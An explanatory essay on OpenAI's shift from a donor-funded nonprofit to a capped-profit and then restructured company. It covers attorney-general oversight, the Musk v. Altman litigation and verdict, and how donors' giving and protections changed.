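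The foundations created by these conversions do not control what the converted business does next. Leemore Dafny, in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019), studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that converted in 11 states. Plans with a large market share before conversion raised their premiums by roughly 13 percent, and rival insurers raised theirs as well. A foundation's grants may have done a lot of good in those states, but they did not necessarily reach the people paying more for insurance.

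The evidence on hospitals is mixed. In *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan asked whether hospitals that became for-profit would cut the kinds of quality that patients cannot easily see. They found that patient deaths rose in the first year or two after conversion, while profits rose and staffing fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. In *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (2014), Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 converted hospitals with 631 similar ones. They found that the converted hospitals' finances improved, but they found no difference in death rates or in the care of poor patients.

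Conversion therefore does not always make an organization behave worse. The harm in the earlier study fits contract-failure theory, since the hospitals seem to have saved money where patients were least likely to notice. The later result suggests that something else can protect patients, perhaps the detailed records that government programs and insurers keep of their treatment. Researchers can also count deaths and compare hundreds of hospitals, but they cannot do this for AI laboratories, because there are only a handful of them and their worst failures may happen only once, if at all.

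Money is also a better substitute for a hospital than for an AI laboratory. If a converted hospital stops treating poor patients, a foundation can pay another hospital to treat them. But if OpenAI releases a dangerous system, the Foundation cannot undo the release by paying another laboratory to be careful. With $167 billion, it could do far more than any of OpenAI's original donors to fund safety research and help society prepare, but it can stop the release only through its control over OpenAI.

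The value of the exchange to a donor thus depends on what the donor was paying for. Someone who gave in 2016 so that the wealth from AI would reach everyone now has a very rich charity working toward something similar, although most of the wealth will go elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave mainly for a say in how OpenAI was run, and the Foundation's grants for curing diseases do not replace that, however well it spends the money.

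## Who can enforce the constraint: attorneys general, donors and Musk v. Altman

The Foundation can stop a dangerous release only if its directors choose to. Similarly, a ban on distributing profits protects donors only if someone enforces it. Suppose a charity's director can quietly take $1 million, with a 10 percent chance of being caught and made to repay it. The director still gains $900,000 on average. The theft would stop being profitable only if getting caught cost the director at least $10 million or were much more likely.

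### Why the job falls to attorneys general

In the United States, enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. A company's shareholders can sue directors who cheat it, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, and courts have usually turned away its donors and beneficiaries. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) reports that courts held that a gift is absolute, so the donor keeps no interest in it, and feared that charities would face endless harassing lawsuits. They made exceptions for people with a "special interest", such as the current minister of a church that a trust supports, but usually kept these exceptions narrow.

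Beneficiaries are also hard to identify. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so letting every beneficiary sue would give more than eight billion people that right.

Hansmann thought that most attorneys general enforced the constraint badly. They commonly assigned little or no staff to nonprofits, and no state had an effective system of financial reporting. The few states that made an organized effort often looked only at charitable trusts. He suspected that this was partly because the law's standards were so low and vague that only the worst frauds were worth pursuing.

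He also expected little from the federal tax authority, although it has its own rule against insiders taking a charity's earnings. Between 1969 and 1974 it audited nearly all private foundations but only 9,000 of the 80,000 public charities that filed returns. Stopping a director from taking too much brings in little tax. The main penalty at the time was withdrawing the charity's tax exemption, which often hurt the people the charity served.

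These observations are 45 years old, and some states may now do more. But donors today still can't be sure that a busy public office will notice a problem and decide it is worth a lawsuit.

### Hansmann's case for letting donors sue

Hansmann proposed letting patrons enforce the constraint themselves. Since he saw the constraint as a kind of contract, he thought a donor had much the same interest in enforcing it as a customer has in enforcing a contract of sale. He favored letting beneficiaries sue too, but thought this less urgent, because someone who accepts a free meal from a charity isn't relying on its nonprofit status.

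The suits he had in mind resemble those shareholders bring on a company's behalf. A donor who had given $100 could sue over the whole $1 million a director had taken, but the money would go back to the charity. To discourage frivolous suits, a court could make the donor put up security for the other side's costs if the case looked weak. It could also reject any settlement that paid the donor more than the cost of suing.

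Hansmann had some evidence that the courts' fear of endless lawsuits was exaggerated. From 1945 until about 1969, Wisconsin let any ten donors or beneficiaries of a charitable trust sue if the attorney general refused to. He found no reported case in which they had done so. New Jersey's courts began letting beneficiaries sue in the late 1960s, and he found no such suits there in the following decade. He concluded that the real difficulty was giving people enough reason to sue.

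That difficulty follows from his own safeguards. A donor who wins a lawsuit gets nothing personally, while the other donors benefit without paying for a lawyer, so many will wait for someone else to pay, as with listener-supported radio.

The evidence from Wisconsin and New Jersey could also mean that a right to sue does little for donors, since nobody used it. But directors may behave better when they know somebody could sue. Galle found that nonprofits spent less on overhead and managers' pay where donors had this right, which fits that explanation.

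### What Delaware and California required of OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring got far more attention than Hansmann would have predicted. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent over a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. California also had authority, because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out his terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

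| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same, as long as the Foundation keeps its special voting shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The same |
| Safety committee | Belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release | The same, with a contract that gives it an effective right of approval |
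| Separate directors | At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, within a year | The same |
| Notice to the state | Before significant changes in governance | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, mission, voting rights or headquarters |
| Regular reporting | None listed | Yearly public reports and regular meetings with the attorney general's office |
| What the state gave up | Its objection to the restructuring | Its objection, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete |

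The rule on safety decisions partly addresses the complaint that a PBC's directors must balance the mission against profit. If OpenAI could save money by doing less safety testing, its directors may not treat the saving as a reason to do so. The safety committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, who was the computer scientist Zico Kolter when the restructuring took effect, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board.

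On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors can still weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. A decision about what to charge poor countries for access, for example, might or might not count as a safety and security matter. The attorneys general secured protections for the Foundation's control and for safety, but they did not restore the cap on investors' profits or the original ban on distributing profits.

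The Foundation's control may also not be permanent, because California's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special voting shares. The attorney general would presumably get 21 days' notice, since giving them up would change who controls the company, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

Only two of the Foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board. The rest may serve on both, which would leave them overseeing decisions they had helped to make. California requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties, but outside lawyers and the company's own compliance officer provide it.

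The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic of the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023. But he was back within days, so the episode does little to show that the board can enforce its decisions.

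### Who checks whether OpenAI complies

Neither state appointed an outside monitor, so the attorneys general have to check compliance themselves. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year. OpenAI helps set the agenda and supplies the information. California's attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major changes that require 21 days' notice. He has to cover everything else with his own staff and budget.

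If OpenAI breaks its promises, California can take it to court in San Francisco, and the memorandum reserves all the attorney general's rights. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* quotes Bonta promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI" and Jennings saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The campaign also proposed five signs the public could watch for over the following year.

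The attorneys general had more leverage before they agreed to OpenAI's restructuring than they do now. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the outcome to acrimonious negotiations between OpenAI and the parties who could block its plans. At the time, up to $20 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on completing the restructuring. To enforce the terms now, an attorney general would have to notice a breach, prove it, and spend public money on a case against a very rich opponent.

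An attorney general's aims also differ from a donor's. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and growth, and its first condition concerns keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. A state official can reasonably want that, but a donor who gave in 2016 to make AI safe had no reason to care where OpenAI was based.

The states' scrutiny also came late for donors. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to convert. More than five years earlier, OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company that received the nonprofit's staff and technology. Neither state's document mentions a review of that transfer.

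People outside government could ask the attorneys general to be stricter, but could not make them. Public Citizen urged both to reject OpenAI's restructuring plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions they set. Elon Musk, the only donor to sue OpenAI over the restructuring, was also one of its competitors.

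### Whether Musk could sue at all

Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use his gifts for a stated charitable purpose. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She called it a toss-up whether such a trust existed.

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the undisputed facts leave only one possible result. The judge denied the request in January 2026, in an order reproduced on FindLaw. The denial allowed Musk to take his claims to trial but did not decide whether he was right. The order is useful to donors because it deals with three common obstacles to a suit like his.

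OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because a donor has no special interest in a trust once the gift is made. American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by a private body of lawyers and judges. The 1959 Restatement of trusts supported OpenAI's argument by denying standing to the settlor, the person who creates a trust, but the 2012 version lists the settlor among those who may sue.

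OpenAI said that California had never adopted the change. The judge replied that the state's courts regularly rely on the newer version, and that California had been moving this way for decades. In 1964 its supreme court let trustees of a charity sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. In the later case about the surgery chair at UCLA, a court held that the attorney general's power did not stop the donor from suing too. The rule is close to what Hansmann proposed, but it protects people who create a charitable trust, not everyone who gives to a nonprofit.

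The second obstacle was how the money had reached OpenAI. In its motion, OpenAI first argued that Musk had not made the cash donations, because they came from donor-advised funds and YC.org. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab*, in which Philip Pinkert sued the charity that ran his donor-advised fund over its fees. He lost because he had given up ownership of the money and had kept no right to decide what fees the fund paid.

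The judge thought Musk's case was different. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money. Musk had kept the right to recommend where the money went and had used it to recommend OpenAI. Neither side could point to a time when the funds had ignored his advice. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

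OpenAI's argument was not frivolous. Donors to a donor-advised fund can take an immediate tax deduction because the money is no longer theirs. But if the argument had succeeded, the only donors under the law would have been organizations such as Vanguard's and Fidelity's charities, which had little reason to care whether OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

The last obstacle was the purpose of the gifts. Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general, while Musk said he had attached conditions, including that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

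The judge held that a gift's specific purpose can match what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital does medical research anyway. In the same way, Musk could have donated on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. The judge left for trial the question of whether he had. Musk also argued that the rule about general gifts applies only to members of the public and not to founders. She called this argument "novel, and unsupported" but did not decide it.

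The order therefore offers little to donors who give to a nonprofit without specifying a purpose and expect it to remain a nonprofit. They may be relying on the legal form as Hansmann described, but they have probably not created a trust they can enforce. A federal trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts, which may read California's law differently.

### The verdict of May 2026

The judge split the trial into a liability phase followed by a remedies phase and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18 to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They decided the same about his claim that Microsoft had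 helped OpenAI break the trust. The judge adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt therefore overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the time limit a technical defense, which understates the verdict, because the jury had to judge what Musk knew and when.

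Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him warning against "creating a precedent to loot charities". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult to win. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the question of when someone learned something is largely factual.

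His warning about a precedent seems exaggerated. A finding that one donor waited too long doesn't permit anyone to loot a charity, and it leaves the judge's reasoning on donors' standing in place. But it gives other charities an argument against donors who wait to see how a reorganization turns out.

### When the three years began

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so he would be too late if he had discovered the breach, or should have discovered it, before August 2021. The table shows when the three years would have ended for each starting point listed.

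| Possible starting point | Date | Three years end |
|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects that he is being "swindled" | 2017 | 2020 |
| Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI LP | August 2018 | August 2021 |
| OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | March 2019 | March 2022 |
| Musk makes his last payment | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 |

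Musk sued in time only if the limitations period began with Microsoft's investment in 2023, or at least well after his last payment. He had filed an earlier suit in state court in February 2024, but even a suit filed on that date would have been too late under any of the other starting dates.

Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, or that he could not have known about it before then. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and its "bare bones" public statements hid the extent of the change. Daily Journal reports that Musk's side dated the breach to 2023 because Microsoft's investment removed the profit caps, but the court described that deal as still having a cap.

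His argument describes a real difficulty for donors. Suppose a charity moves a tenth of its work into a company every year for ten years. If a donor sues after the first year, a judge may see a harmless experiment under the charity's control. The donor would have a much stronger case after seven years. But if the donor should have understood the plan at the end of the first year, the three-year limit for suing would expire at the end of the fourth, when the charity still had six tenths of its work.

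OpenAI's donors faced a similar choice. If the limitations period started with the announcement in March 2019, they had until March 2022 to sue, eight months before ChatGPT came out. At that point the nonprofit still controlled the company, and a donor would have been suing over profits that might never exist. Assurances from the charity can lengthen the delay, since a donor who believes them has no reason to sue.

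The counterargument is that OpenAI publicly announced the main change, the creation of the capped-profit company, and that Musk had received draft terms more than six months earlier. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was public in July 2019. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That remark is hard to reconcile with his learning of the problem only in 2023, even if he didn't know every detail.

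Time limits also protect people who had no part in the original promise. Employees joined OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $13 billion, on the understanding that its structure was legal. If a donor could wait until the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and then undo that structure, few investors would fund a company started by a charity.

If the time limit for suing starts when the donor learns of a breach, it most helps donors who could not have known earlier. Musk had been co-chair, his employee Shivon Zilis was on OpenAI's board, and Altman wrote to him directly. This access let him check on the laboratory, but it also made it harder for him to claim that he had not known about a breach. A small donor might have a better excuse for suing late, but would be much less likely to have attached a purpose to the gift or to be able to pay for the case.

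### A donor who was also a competitor

The case is an awkward test of Hansmann's proposal, because Musk had started a rival company, xAI, before he sued. Savitt accused him of holding back his claims so he could use them as a weapon against a competitor. Courts had worried about this kind of harassing lawsuit when they denied donors standing to sue.

Hansmann's safeguards would not have screened out Musk's suit. They stop a donor from profiting through a judgment or settlement, but a competitor can gain just from the charity losing. Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end its for-profit status. Either remedy could have helped xAI, Musk's competing AI company, even if he received no money from the suit.

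Musk's rivalry with OpenAI also helps to solve the problem Hansmann found in Wisconsin, where nobody sued. An ordinary donor has little reason to spend millions of dollars on a case whose benefits go to everyone else, but Musk had the money and a commercial reason to spend it. A rival may be a poor judge of what is good for a charity, but may also be the only donor willing to fund such a case. Musk's case made public a great deal about OpenAI that other donors could not have found out for themselves.

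### What a donor can count on

A donor who gives a modest sum without conditions has to rely on the attorney general to enforce the constraint. The 2025 agreements show that this can help, because without pressure from the two states the Foundation might have lost control of the company. But the states acted late and settled for less than the nonprofit had before. A donor who finds the terms too weak can write to the attorney general, as Public Citizen did, but has no clear way to go further.

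A written restriction like the UCLA donor's is stronger, particularly if it names events that the donor can see. A donor to an AI laboratory could forbid it to move researchers funded by the gift, or the technology they develop, into a company that can pay investors. The agreement could also require written notice of any such plan and name another charity to receive any remaining money. Under these terms, the 2019 transfer would have been a clear breach with a known date, and the donor would have known the deadline for suing.

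A donor can most easily obtain such a clause while the laboratory still needs the money, as OpenAI needed Musk's. It would still have limits, because by the time OpenAI moved its staff, his gifts had mostly been spent on salaries and rent. Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those gifts, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. The expert had been testifying for about an hour when the verdict came in, so no court has ruled on whether a donor can claim a share of what a gift helped build.

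Some large donors may have no more protection than the public has. Open Philanthropy called its $30 million grant to OpenAI "general support", so it was probably a gift for general purposes rather than a charitable trust. While Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, he could object as a director, and he could perhaps have sued under the reasoning a California court applied to trustees in 1964. After he left the board in 2021, Open Philanthropy had to depend on the attorneys general, as the public does.

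## How funders behaved after OpenAI turned commercial

Donors who cannot go to court can still stop giving. If OpenAI's donors had trusted it because of the nondistribution constraint, they should have given less once the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a company that could pay investors. Gifts to the nonprofit did almost disappear, but it had also almost stopped needing them, which makes the drop weaker evidence of lost trust.

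### Gifts to the nonprofit after 2018

These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the tax filings that ProPublica collects:

| Year | Contributions | The nonprofit's expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 19.9 |
| 2022 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
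| 2024 | 0.004 | 7.8 | 14.0 |

About four fifths of the money given after 2018 arrived in 2019. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March of that year, and the filings do not show how much of the 2019 money came in before the announcement.

Much of the $2.7 million in contributions for 2020 probably came from Musk. He paid $12.7 million in rent over four years, or roughly $260,000 a month, and stopped in September 2020. If he paid evenly and OpenAI counted the rent as a contribution, he supplied about $2.3 million that year. Musk, who later sued OpenAI over its commercial turn, may therefore have been its last large regular donor.

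The filings do not name donors, but they give some indication of how much the others gave. To show that it has broad public support, an American charity reports how much it received over five years from individuals, companies and private foundations that each directly gave more than 2 percent of its total support. It counts only the part of each donor's gifts above 2 percent. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) lists $41.0 million for 2016 to 2020. The figure for 2019 to 2023 is zero, although the threshold had dropped to about $836,000.

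If OpenAI filled in both forms correctly, its large direct donors had given almost all of their money by the end of 2018, before the announcement. They may have stopped then or switched to donor-advised funds, which count as public charities and so don't appear in this figure. Most of the $33.6 million for 2019 must have come through such charities, unless more than 40 smaller donors gave it directly.

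The $5.0 million given in 2023 is puzzling because the nonprofit hardly seemed short of rich backers, with Microsoft investing $10 billion in the company that year. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) doesn't identify the source, but it shows that the money did not come from a government or a related organization. Whoever gave it evidently wasn't put off by the capped-profit company. They do not seem to have attached lasting conditions either, since the nonprofit held no donor-restricted money at the end of the year.

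### Donors who became investors

Reid Hoffman is the clearest case of a donor who became an investor. His charitable foundation was among the main donors in 2018, and OpenAI (2019) named it as one of the first investors in the capped-profit company.

This does not show that Hoffman had lost trust in the nonprofit. Like Tallinn's shares in AI companies, the investment could pay for more philanthropy later. Under the first round's terms, the foundation could receive up to 100 times its investment and would also have to use that money for charity, so even a foundation that trusted the laboratory completely might prefer to invest rather than donate.

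Hoffman also stayed on the nonprofit's board, and the filings list him as a director every year from 2019 to 2023. Under OpenAI's rules for the new company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did could not vote on matters such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules could have somewhat reassured a donor who worried about the change, though the board itself had to apply them.

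The other investor OpenAI named was Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that seems to have been a new funder, since it was not on the 2015 list of donors. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, says in Lazarus (2026), *OpenAI's original VC bet*, that Altman went looking for money after Musk had balked at his pledge and demanded control. Khosla put in $50 million for 5 percent of the business. The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy it looked.

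Khosla said he had wanted to make AI widely available and to keep Chinese companies from dominating it. He does not say in this account that the cap on profits attracted or deterred him. He was speaking seven years later, as a shareholder in a company that Musk was suing, so his unflattering description of Musk deserves some caution.

Khosla's investment shows how much easier it was to raise money by selling a stake. His firm's check matched everything the nonprofit had received in 2018, its best year for gifts. A cap of 100 times the investment would have limited the firm's return to $5 billion. At OpenAI's late-2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 0.4 percent stake would be worth that much. The firm's 5 percent stake has presumably shrunk as OpenAI sold more shares, but the firm may well have gained from the removal of the cap in 2025.

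Microsoft also went from helping the nonprofit to investing in the company. In 2016 it supplied discounted computing power in return for publicity. It was not part of the first round, as Fortune (2019) reported, but invested $1 billion separately in July 2019. This was more than seven times all the contributions the nonprofit had declared by the end of 2020.

Open Philanthropy did not make another grant to the nonprofit on the scale of its first. Its $30 million was due over three years from 2017, and the nonprofit's total contributions for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were too small to include another $10 million payment. This does not show whether Open Philanthropy had lost confidence, thought OpenAI no longer needed the money, or had always meant to stop after three years. The filings also do not show when Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel and Infosys stopped giving, or whether they ever gave much.

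### Lost trust or less need

The simplest explanation for the fall in gifts is that the nonprofit had little to spend them on. Its staff moved to the company in 2019, and its expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million. It ended that year with enough money to cover more than nine years of expenses at the lower level. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, donors give less to an organization that already has plenty, even if they trust it completely.

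OpenAI had also stopped seeking its main funding from gifts because it expected to need billions of dollars. Even Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, attributes the 2019 change to OpenAI's belief that donations could not supply enough capital.

The order of events supports this explanation too. Musk ended his quarterly gifts in 2017, and OpenAI raised only about half of what it hoped for in 2018. Altman testified that Musk's departure that year raised "questions about what this would mean for our funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The shortage of gifts therefore helped to cause the commercial turn and can't simply have been a reaction to it.

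The best evidence that lost trust mattered is again about Musk, who publicly complained about Microsoft's hold on OpenAI in the month of his last payment. But he had kept paying after OpenAI created its capped-profit company, and by 2020 OpenAI could easily afford its own rent. He may have stopped because he was angry, because OpenAI no longer needed his money, or both.

The evidence would be much stronger if it included a letter from a donor who refused a 2019 request for money from OpenAI because investors could now profit. No such letter has been published, but most donors' correspondence is private, and only Musk's became the subject of a trial.

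Gifts will now be an even poorer measure of trust. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Someone with $1 million to give has little reason to give it to a charity with $167 billion, however well its directors behave.

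### What happens when other charities start selling

Researchers have studied many ordinary charities that earn money from sales. Hung (2021), in *Decomposing the Effect of Commercialization on Nonprofit Donations*, used national data on American human service organizations, such as food banks and shelters. An extra dollar of commercial income was associated with 14 cents less in donations.

Charities may also ask for less when they have other income, and Hung tried to separate this from donors' own reactions. Reduced fundraising explained up to 16 percent of the effect, or about 2 of the 14 cents. Most of the rest could reflect donors' reactions, but the drop in giving doesn't show whether donors thought the charity no longer needed them or thought it had put money ahead of its mission.

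Hung's earlier study, *Commercialization and nonprofit donations* (2020), combined 295 estimates from 25 studies and found that commercial income slightly reduces donations. The reduction was larger when the income came from activities close to the charity's mission. This makes more sense if donors think customers are already paying for the work they would have funded than if they mainly fear the charity will drift from its mission. Selling unrelated goods seems more likely to cause that drift.

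Herzer and Nunnenkamp followed American charities that work in poor countries and also found that commercial income reduced donations in the long run. Government grants increased donations, so income from other sources does not always discourage donors. An extra dollar spent on fundraising brought in almost five dollars of new donations. A large fall in donations may therefore result from a charity ending its fundraising, even if donors still trust it.

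These results do not apply well to OpenAI. Gifts to its nonprofit fell by about $31 million between 2019 and 2020. If each extra dollar of sales reduced gifts by 14 cents, OpenAI would have needed about $220 million of extra sales to cause that fall. In 2020 it offered paid access to its technology only through a private trial with selected developers, so it is unlikely to have sold nearly that much. Its new money came from investors, and none of the three studies measured the effect of investment.

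The studies also average over many charities, most of which have far more donors than OpenAI had. One person supplied about 29 percent of OpenAI's contributions up to 2020, so a quarrel with that donor could affect its income more than any general tendency among donors.

More importantly, the studies do not test what happens when a charity weakens the nondistribution constraint. A museum that opens a gift shop still has to keep the profits, whereas OpenAI let investors take a share of its profits. If donors care about where profits go, they should react more strongly to OpenAI's change than to a gift shop. A study of donations to charities before and after they formed joint ventures with investors would be a closer comparison.

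### Whether donors changed their terms

Donors who lose trust in the legal form can keep giving but ask for more protection in the gift agreement, such as written restrictions, payment in stages, regular reports, or a right to redirect the money if the nonprofit converts.

Suppose a donor promises a laboratory $12 million in four yearly payments of $3 million. The laboratory converts to a company after the third payment, having spent $8 million. The donor can withhold the last $3 million, and a clause covering unspent money could send another $1 million to a different charity, but the $8 million already spent is gone. Recovering a share of whatever that money helped to build would require a much more far-reaching clause, and the laboratory's future investors would probably object to it.

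Musk and Open Philanthropy both paid in installments before OpenAI turned commercial, so payment in stages is not a response to that change. The new reporting duties that OpenAI accepted in 2025 came from the attorneys general, not from its donors.

In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, Philanthropy Roundtable points out that courts do not always treat a gift agreement as a binding contract, and that donors often lack standing to enforce one. The organization speaks for donors' interests and was already campaigning for stronger donor rights before the verdict. It has introduced a model bill in several states that would let donors sue to enforce gift agreements.

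Philanthropy Roundtable thinks Musk's case against OpenAI left open whether a donor can rely on an implied contract with a nonprofit's founders instead of a gift agreement. Musk had claimed that he and Altman made a binding agreement in 2015 to create a nonprofit. If a court accepted such a claim, a donor who helps found an organization could hold the other founders to what they wrote in emails. That would do little for a later donor who never exchanged emails with the founders.

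It also discusses how donors will respond in the long run to a nonprofit that controls large for-profit companies. It predicts that other philanthropists will have the risk "in the back of their minds", which is a reasonable guess, but it names no donor who has refused to give or rewritten an agreement because of OpenAI. Such agreements are usually private, so donors could be changing them without outsiders noticing.

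Leaders of other nonprofits and foundations also worry that OpenAI's structure blurs the line between philanthropy and corporate power, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). At the time, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. These worries are not evidence that anyone's giving has changed.

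Lawyers have drawn lessons too, though mainly for founders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024), by the attorney Jesse Finfrock, recommends that a nonprofit and its for-profit partner have separate lawyers, that each board include directors without conflicting interests, and that outside experts value any equity used as pay. The nonprofit must also receive at least fair market value for whatever it hands over, which is hard to establish for unfinished technology. A donor could ask about these points before giving and make the gift depend on the answers.

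### The legal form of later laboratories

Finfrock calls OpenAI's original decision to become a charity "perhaps regretful". Founders who agree may start a company instead, to avoid having to convert later. Donors would then lack the nondistribution constraint from the start, rather than losing it partway through.

Musk himself launched xAI as a for-profit. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he had done so if he really believed that advanced AI belonged in an open-source nonprofit, KTVU reports. The question is fair, and his choice counts against the idea that he thought only a nonprofit could be trusted with AI. It is weaker evidence of what he wanted as a donor to a laboratory that other people might come to own.

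One laboratory cannot show a trend, and even a full count of those founded since 2023 would be hard to interpret. A laboratory that trains large models needs more capital than donors are likely to give, so its founders have reason to form a company whatever they think of OpenAI. A small group that studies AI safety and sells nothing may register as a charity simply because its funders can give only to charities. To learn whether OpenAI's history changed anyone's mind, a researcher would have to find organizations that could have taken either form and ask their funders what conditions they had set.
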